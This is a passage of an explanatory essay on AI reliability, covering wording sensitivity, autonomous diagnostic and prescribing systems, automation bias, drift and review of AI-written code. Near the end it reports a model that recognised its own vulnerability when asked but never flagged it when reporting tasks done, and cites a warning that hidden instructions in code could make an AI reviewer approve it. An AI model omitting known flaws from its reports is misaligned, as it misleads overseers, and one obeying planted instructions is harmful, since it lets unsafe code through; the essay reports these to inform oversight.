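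Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how much a question's wording affects a model's answer. They took questions from two factual sets and two mathematics sets, and had a model reword each one in several ways. Automatic checks then removed any version that changed the meaning or was too close to the original. People who read about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the set, had exactly the same meaning. Faghih and colleagues put the questions to 13 models with the random draw switched off, so that any differences in the answers would come from the wording.

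Average accuracy hardly moved, usually by less than 5 percentage points, but individual results changed much more often. These are the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Questions | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
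| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Some of the conflicts on the factual questions are less serious than they sound. Faghih and colleagues graded these answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model counts as inconsistent if it guessed wrongly on one wording and admitted ignorance on another. But a test that uses one wording per question can still hide a great deal of inconsistency. A small Qwen model scored 16.9 per cent on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and when its most common result across all the wordings counted as its answer. Those two results differed on 23 per cent of the questions, but the overall score was the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

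Larger models were more consistent. On the school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen3 model gave conflicting results on 48 per cent of questions and the largest on 16 per cent. Letting models reason at length before answering also helped. Having a model rewrite the question before answering it had mixed effects on SimpleQA. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent because it declined to answer far less often.

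None of the 13 models is among the best of late 2026, and newer ones may well be less sensitive. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 law school admission questions stayed within 2 percentage points whichever instructions they received, such as being told to act as an expert. That study didn't reword the questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) did reword its questions, which were about whom or what to protect first in an emergency. Across 262 of them, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their overall choices, though the paper doesn't extend this to every possible rewording. Both results are about averages, which were also fairly steady in Faghih and colleagues' study, so individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

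Other kinds of software can also treat similar inputs very differently, like the imaginary reactor software that failed only for breaks 11 centimetres wide. But an engineer can look for such a boundary by testing widths on either side of it. Nobody has an equivalent scale for the distance between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which Rabanser and colleagues give as an example of the same instruction in different words.

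### Nothing precise to test against

Compiler testers can find a mistake by comparing two compilers because the language standard defines what a program should do. No document specifies how a model should answer a question about Richard Feynman. The 80 different answers might all have been acceptable, or all have contained the same error, and we can't tell which by counting them. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether people must read AI-written code, since a short request leaves most of the program unspecified.

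Some tasks have a clear right answer, such as a mathematics problem or the tax on a payslip. For these, a tester can estimate a frozen model's error rate from a random sample of real questions, as engineers did for the reactor, even if the model's wording varies from one run to the next. For open-ended tasks, someone first has to decide what counts as a bad answer, and careful readers may disagree.

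The draft European rules for medicine factories require identical inputs to give identical outputs in critical tasks. This criterion is easy to check but has little to do with accuracy. A company could meet it without changing the model, by saving the first answer to every prompt and returning that answer whenever the same prompt came in again. If 1 in 20 of the first answers was wrong, 1 in 20 of the saved answers would be wrong too, and everyone who later entered one of those prompts would get the same mistake.

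## Medical AI that acts without a clinician checking each result

Software that diagnoses patients has to handle inputs it has never received before. An eye clinic couldn't rely on saved answers, for example, because two photographs of the same eye are never exactly alike. Even so, US clinics have been able since 2018 to use IDx-DR, a machine-learning system, to detect an eye disease without a specialist looking at the photographs. In October 2026, a trial began in Utah in which an app uses AI to prescribe acne medicines, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it.

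### A diagnosis from four photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-detecting layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets staff at a family doctor's practice test for retinopathy during an ordinary visit.

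A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are, a second looks for signs of the disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and gives one of two results. If it detects "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, the patient should see a specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should be tested again later.

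Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at 10 practices on 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with a different camera and scanned the thickness of each retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote, without knowing the software's result.

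Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that made the system and paid for the trial. To prevent interference, another firm locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

For 819 patients, both the software and the reading centre produced a result:

| Software's result | Experts found the disease | Experts did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
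| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

The system identified 87.4 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5 per cent of people without it (its specificity). The researchers had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases, and after a statistical adjustment the figures were 87.2 and 90.7 per cent.

The system met the trial's targets of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. But only 198 of the patients had the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 91 per cent. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent.

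IDx-DR missed about 1 in 8 people with the disease. That would be unacceptable in a reactor protection system, but the fairest comparison is with the care these patients would otherwise have had. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases by the same standard, and many patients would not have been examined. The cases IDx-DR missed were also mostly less severe. On the experts' scale, more-than-mild retinopathy starts at level 35, and the software detected every patient at level 43 or above. But it missed some people with swelling, including 3 of the 19 whose swelling the scans revealed.

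The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives another reason for tolerating missed cases. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next test offers another chance to find it. This argument would fail if the software missed the same patient for the same reason every year, as the payroll program underpays the same employee every month. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 patients 10 times each, using three operators and two cameras. For 23 patients the result never changed, and for the other it changed once. If the software wrongly clears a patient, retesting the next day would therefore probably give the same result. A test a year later is more useful because the disease may have worsened, and the software is better at detecting severe disease.

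The FDA required IDx to measure how much its program's results varied with the user and the camera. This study was more useful than a test of determinism, because a locked program might give identical results for identical photographs and still change a patient's diagnosis when a different nurse takes the photograph.

### What the authorisation allows

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics may use it only with photographs from the Topcon NW400 camera, the model used in the trial. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight, and the FDA describes the intended patients as having no visual symptoms.

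The system looks for one disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 6 of them received a "not detected" result. Those results were correct under the software's specification, but a specialist looking at the same photographs might have noticed the enlarged cup. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the system doesn't screen for other diseases, and recommends that patients still see an eye specialist as usual.

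IDx-DR also gives no result when the photographs are too poor. If three attempts fail, staff use drops to widen the patient's pupils and try up to three more times. Of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade, 33 never got a result from IDx-DR. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would send home people who needed treatment. The FDA says clinics should immediately retest these patients or refer them to a specialist. If clinics refer all 33, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88 per cent, reach a specialist.

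Refusals were rare in the trial but can be common elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of a different system, made by Google, in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images, partly because nurses were working in poorly lit rooms. A system can avoid many mistakes by refusing hard cases, but someone then has to see those patients.

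The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR, rather than the clinician, is liable for the software's mistakes under its contracts, and calls this arrangement exceptional. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason to find errors. But a patient can claim only after someone discovers that the software missed the disease, which may be years later.

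The evidence from later use is harder to interpret than the trial. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, another 2026 review, mentions Dutch research that put sensitivity between 79 and 91 per cent and specificity between 85 and 94 per cent, depending on the grading standard. Part of the apparent variation in accuracy therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as the right answer. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) examines the system's use on inpatients at a diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany, who may be sicker than the people in the US trial. The version it describes sorts patients into four grades of severity rather than giving one of two results, so the US figures don't directly apply to it.

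The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. Other companies have followed, and the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a system called AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer.

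### AI prescriptions in Utah

If an eye test wrongly refers a patient, a specialist examines them before any treatment, but a prescription leads straight to treatment. Utah has nevertheless allowed a few companies to try automating prescriptions, under temporary agreements that relax state rules on who may practise medicine.

The first pilot involves Doctronic, whose AI handles renewals of medicines a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or the patient may have started another drug. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the board learned of the pilot only after it had started and called for its immediate suspension. State officials replied that companies must submit a detailed safety plan.

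After about three months, clinicians were still authorising every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of the AI's decisions in the next phase.

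The second pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets AI start a new treatment. Adults with mild or moderate acne use a Nolla Health app to answer questions about their health and photograph their faces from several angles. The AI can choose only from topical treatments that the company has approved in advance. It refers patients who need other medicines to a clinician.

The company relaxes the checking in three stages:

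| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Review a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a final sample of 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions. It also says that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI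 and physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The company also sends the state monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and says the state does not endorse the technology. As with IDx-DR, the company must accept responsibility, because the agreement forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs.

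It is less clear whether federal law allows any of this. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's review. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, raises a similar question about AI renewals and doubts that it is wise to let a machine prescribe independently.

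### What a few hundred patients can show

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the calculation used for the reactor gives 95 per cent confidence that the AI's error rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. These limits are useful for a cream that might irritate the skin, but much too loose for a drug that could kill someone. They are also little help in detecting rare reactions, because a serious side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of not appearing among 500 patients.

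The rule for moving to the next stage is even looser, because it requires 95 per cent agreement rather than a perfect record. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 per cent. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 8 per cent would have an 18 per cent chance of meeting the target. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true figure is close to that, about four disagreements are likely among the first 100 patients.

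A physician can disagree with the AI without the AI being wrong, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams for the same patient. Agreement doesn't prove that a prescription is right either, because the physician may have the same incomplete information as the AI. For example, doctors usually avoid some acne creams during pregnancy. If the app's questions didn't establish whether a patient was pregnant, a physician who read only her answers could make the same mistake as the AI.

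In the third stage, physicians see only some of the prescriptions. Suppose the AI issues 500 in a month, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and a physician reviews 50. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰

or about 64 per cent. On average the sample would contain one of the month's 10 wrong prescriptions, and the other nine patients would carry on using the wrong cream unless they complained. Over three such samples, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 95 per cent. A sampling audit can therefore reveal a poor error rate fairly soon, but it protects few individual patients. Patients' own complaints matter more here than they did in the Horizon case, because the app asks about progress every week and lets patients message a physician.

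All these figures assume that the physician recognises every error in front of her.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

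| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The right suggestions probably also helped them, so the gap between the two columns overstates how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy. Also, no real patient depended on the answers. But a real system would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and people who rarely see errors may become less alert to them.

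More recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue image consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

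Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They were given six written cases along with a chatbot's advice, which they were free to ignore. The group that received sound advice throughout scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent.

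These results weaken the case for relying on the Utah physicians' reviews. If a reviewer recognises only 45 per cent of errors, as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, the chance that a sample of 50 reveals an error falls from 64 to 36 per cent. Automation bias could also account for some of the agreement counted towards the 95 per cent target, since a physician who sees the AI's prescription before forming her own opinion may agree with it partly because she has seen it.

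In the IDx-DR trial, the experts graded the eyes without knowing the software's result. Nolla Health could similarly have a physician choose a treatment based on the patient's photographs and answers before seeing the AI's choice, then compare the two. Doing this for every patient would take as long as ordinary prescribing, but doing it for 50 patients a month would be feasible.

Some evidence suggests that review helps when people form their opinions separately and the software passes on the cases that are difficult for it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept its reading of a scan or rely on a clinician's. On British mammograms, the method produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the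 usual readings by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. The researchers calculated this from old records, so clinicians working with the system every day might behave differently.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their reviews valuable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors as a safeguard also has to make sure they keep practising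 without the AI.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* lists the system as class IIa in Europe, a class that requires this assessment.

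The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It requires people to check each result only when a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A European clinic could therefore probably use IDx-DR without a specialist reading each photograph, as long as a suitable person monitored its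 performance and could stop using it.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applies these rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Ben Green objects to laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies assign them. Requiring it can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and letting the organisation blame the overseer when something goes wrong. The quality team that approved every risk rating from its AI tool, including the wrong ones for the packaging site, met a requirement for human review but gained very little from it.

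Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it asks for effective oversight, so a person who approves everything without the time or information to disagree would not satisfy it. That is a good answer in principle, but to enforce the requirement a regulator would need to know how often overseers catch errors, and the article sets no figure and prescribes no test. Green proposes that an organisation should have to show that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. A hospital could do this by slipping known mistakes into the work that reviewers see, as Drapeau suggests for medicine factories.

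### When the patients or the cameras change

A frozen model can become less accurate because its inputs change. Engineers call this drift. For example, a clinic may buy a new camera, hire staff who take blurrier photographs, or begin to treat older patients, who more often have cataracts.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory set of photographs, 10 percentage points more than IDx-DR found in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the clinics' less practised photographers and less carefully selected patients. They also think the clinic trial used a stricter standard, because its experts saw wider, stereoscopic pictures that showed disease that was not visible in the software's photographs.

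A "detected" result is less likely to be correct where fewer patients have the disease, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the trial, 24 per cent of patients had the disease, and 73 per cent of those with a "detected" result had it. Suppose another practice tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's adjusted rates, the software would correctly detect 87 of them and raise 84 false alarms, so about half of its referrals would be right. Specialists there might take the referrals less seriously, even though the software would be working as it did in the trial.

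Hospitals saw a sudden case of drift in 2020. Many US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. Some of these alerts were probably justified, since the remaining patients were sicker. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off because it was producing spurious alerts.

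People noticed the problem with the sepsis model because it raised too many alarms. A model that starts to miss cases is harder to notice. When IDx-DR refers someone unnecessarily, the specialist who examines the patient discovers the mistake. But a patient who has the disease and is wrongly cleared goes home, and perhaps nobody looks at her eyes again for a year. A clinic that learned only from its referrals would therefore know almost nothing about its missed cases.

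Measuring missed cases requires examining a random sample of the patients the software has cleared. In the trial, 25 of 581 such patients had the disease, or 4.3 per cent. A clinic that sends 100 of its cleared patients to a specialist each year should expect to find about four missed cases. Finding seven would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because chance would produce seven or more about one year in seven. A manufacturer that collected ten such examinations from each of 1,000 clinics would have 10,000, enough to detect a rise from 4.3 to 5.5 per cent. It could also compare clinics with different patients and equipment.

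Other warning signs cost less to collect. A sudden rise in rejected photographs may mean a lens is dirty, and a change in the share of "detected" results may mean the patients have changed. Neither sign shows whether the diagnoses are right, but a clinic could use either to decide when to pay for a specialist's examinations. PIC/S proposes similar monitoring of inputs for medicine factories.

Correcting drift usually means changing the software, which means proving again that it works. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required a protocol specifying how large a change must be to require a new submission before the company can sell the updated system. Innolitics lists a June 2022 FDA decision on a later version, four years after the original authorisation.

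## AI-written code and whether people must read it

Programmers, much like the physicians in Utah, increasingly have to approve work that an AI has done. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covers the company's stock-market filing, gives a similar figure.

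Some people in the industry expect programmers to stop reading AI-written code, because hardly anyone reads what a compiler produces. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 article by a security company, reports that this argument came up repeatedly at a conference of AI engineers. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, presents plain English as the next step after programming languages, which freed people from writing machine instructions. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that early compilers had bugs, and that programmers read the lower-level code when a program went wrong. They stopped as compilers improved, and the same could happen with AI.

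### One request, two correct programs

The usual objection is that language models, unlike compilers, aren't repeatable. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a compiler as turning structured input into predictable output, while a model infers what somebody probably wants. Loukides argues that programmers need one fixed text that specifies exactly what the computer will do. If they regenerated a program from a prompt for every change, the new version might differ from the old one throughout, and they couldn't tell whether they were getting closer to a working program. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help much, because the prompt would still change and the vendor might update the model.

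Suppose an employer asks a model for code that pays a $500 bonus to "everyone who has worked here for a year". Amira worked there for eight months, left, and came back six months ago. Two different programs could each do what the employer asked. One adds up all her service, gets 14 months and pays her. The other counts only the six months since she came back and doesn't pay her.

Making the model deterministic wouldn't settle whether Amira should get the bonus. The model might write the first program every time, and that would be wrong if the employer had meant the second. Loukides's worry would be justified if the employer generated new code every month, since Amira might then qualify in May and not in June. But Das (2025) points out that programmers normally keep the generated code and edit it, whereas they throw away a compiler's output and produce it again from the source.

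Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that the important difference between programming languages and prompts is that programming languages have a defined meaning and prompts don't. The Java language specification is 892 pages long, and if a program doesn't behave as specified, somebody can fix the bug in the Java tools. Vando imagines a compiler that randomly chooses which of the processor's registers holds each value. The machine code would differ every time, but every version of a program that pays bonuses would pay the same people.

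The bonus example supports Vando, because no document specifies which of the two programs is right. The employer could add "in their current job", but would then have to deal with unpaid leave and people who transferred from another branch. Vando notes that a prompt precise enough to have a defined meaning starts to look like a programming language.

Trail of Bits objects that models vary and that they don't reliably preserve meaning. In its article's example, three leading models received a seemingly precise request to rewrite in Python a C function that adds 1 to a number. All three produced the same code. But if the number is already the largest that a C integer can hold, adding 1 is undefined behaviour in C and anything may happen, while Python gives a larger number. None of the responses accounted for the difference.

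The three models agreed, so randomness wasn't the problem. Their Python code gives the right answer for every number where C defines one. Trail of Bits acknowledges that nobody could translate the remaining case exactly without knowing what the original programmer expected to happen. The difficulty, as with Amira's bonus, is that nobody wrote the intention down.

In *"Determinism" is the Biggest Cope in AI Adoption*, Haldar and Chung (2026) argue critics shouldn't demand repeatability at all. Haldar points out that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and recommends detailed specifications, tests and feedback. Chung accuses the critics of confusing repeatability with correctness, and prefers Six Sigma, a method in which manufacturers set an acceptable defect rate and keep measuring the actual rate. The employer could run the bonus code on a sample of staff records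 and count the mistakes. This would work whether or not the model was random, but somebody would first have to decide whether paying Amira was a mistake.

Chung goes too far in using Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ever have guaranteed that software works. The theorem rules out a single automatic method for deciding whether any given program works. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the developers of the CompCert compiler did for most of their code.

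### Testing the program instead of the model

Once the model has finished writing the code, the employer has an ordinary program. It will normally pay the same people whenever it gets the same staff records, even if the model would write different code tomorrow. A human programmer wouldn't write identical code twice either, and nobody distrusts payroll software for that reason. The employer can test the finished program like any other, so the employer checks the program rather than the model.

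Tests helped Trail of Bits catch a mistake of this kind. Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, crashed on a developer's computer. Claude identified a complicated function as the cause and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but the tool then reported nothing and failed its existing tests. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's computer treated as the same file.

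Those tests were useful partly because they existed before Claude changed the code. If a model writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. A model that counts Amira's total service will probably also write a test that requires her to get the bonus, and the program will pass. *I still care about the code* says its author wants to stay on top of at least the test code.

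Everyone who uses a given version of a compiler benefits from other people's checks on it, whether or not the compiler is deterministic. A newly generated program has no such history of checks, and it may change again within hours. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Developers can rerun automated tests after every change, but most of those tests cover only cases that a person or model specified in advance.

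Testing with typical inputs is also poor protection against attackers. If a program mishandles one input in a billion, ordinary users will rarely encounter the fault and random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can send it as often as she likes. Engineers call faults that attackers can exploit "vulnerabilities", and much of the research on AI-written code is about them.

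### How often generated code is unsafe

Published rates of security flaws in AI-written code vary widely. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48 to 62 per cent of the results. The rate was 87 per cent for tasks involving integer arithmetic, so the average depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 AI-written files in public projects, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1 per cent of them. Python files had the highest rates.

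Neither figure shows whether people would have done better. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from AI agents with 4,027 from people. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally approves before it is added. Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9 per cent of the agents' changes and 4.6 per cent of the people's.

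Kraishan also looked for signs that developers had undone a change within 90 days of accepting it. These signs appeared for 6.1 per cent of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 per cent of human changes and 14.5 per cent of changes by an agent called Devin. The agents may have received easier tasks, and the data end in July 2025, a long time ago for this technology. But the results make it hard to argue that code needs more reading just because an AI wrote it.

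Newer models still write vulnerable code, especially when the surrounding code is unsafe. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 places in real open-source programs where the code had once contained a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. The agents had to rewrite the deleted code at each place from a short description. Each task had two versions, one in which most of the similar code elsewhere in the program followed a safe pattern and one in which most of it didn't. The researchers then ran the rewritten code on an input known to trigger the original error.

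OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error 91 per cent of the time when the code elsewhere was safe, but 42 per cent of the time when it was unsafe. Across five agents, including ones that used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35 percentage points. A general reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results to 100 and 68 per cent, which still left a gap of 32 points. The researchers picked places where a mistake was likely, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary work. They suggest that one old vulnerability can lead to many new ones, because each unsafe copy becomes an example for later code.

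### How well reviewers find faults

If tests miss a vulnerability, someone may still notice it by reading the code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) doubts that people are good at this. He cites *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a paper about Microsoft which found that reviews mainly spread knowledge and made code easier to maintain. He thinks AI makes the problem worse, because a model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error. The reviewer sees that the tests pass and approves the change, so the review gives only an appearance of safety. Monperrus would have separate AI agents review most changes, and have people review high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

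His criticism of human review is persuasive and is consistent with the experiments on automation bias in doctors. His case that agents do better is weaker, because he presents no new experiment and much of his evidence concerns agents fixing bugs that had already been reported, which is a different skill from noticing unreported ones.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, collected 174 changes to open-source Python programs that had each introduced a bug developers later fixed, and checked whether AI reviewers pointed out the bug. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead measures how many of the human reviewers' issues an AI also raises. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review vulnerable code that they had just written.

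| Test | What the AI had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues, best systems | A known bug in each change | About 33% |
| Pereira and colleagues, Google's Gemini Code Assist | A known bug in each change | 8.1% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that people had raised | About 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | A vulnerability in the agent's own code | 69.9% |

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that it took four tools together to reach about 40 per cent, and cites another benchmark on which the strongest tool scores 73 to 77 per cent. The results differ so much that a company would learn little about its own code from any one of them. The best systems in Pereira and colleagues' test used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may do better. That test included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether AI reviewers find more or fewer bugs than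 people do.

A reviewer can also seem helpful while missing most bugs. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 per cent of the known bugs, yet 78 per cent of its comments were useful. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1 per cent of the findings from the company's AI reviewer as incorrect. That is a good result, but it measures false alarms, not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

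Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 changes each contain a vulnerability, and one reviewer finds 70. An equally good second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would find 21 of the remaining 30. If it had the same blind spots, it would find none. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests using different models, including some that specialise in security. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in the code that make an AI reviewer approve it, which wouldn't work on a person.

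Somebody also has to ask for the review. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether its code had any bugs, it identified the vulnerability in 76 per cent of cases. But when it reported finishing the tasks, it never warned that the code might contain the vulnerability.

### What companies still read

Some companies already rely on AI to review AI-written code, without waiting for better evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 14 per cent said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found many AI-written pull requests get no review.

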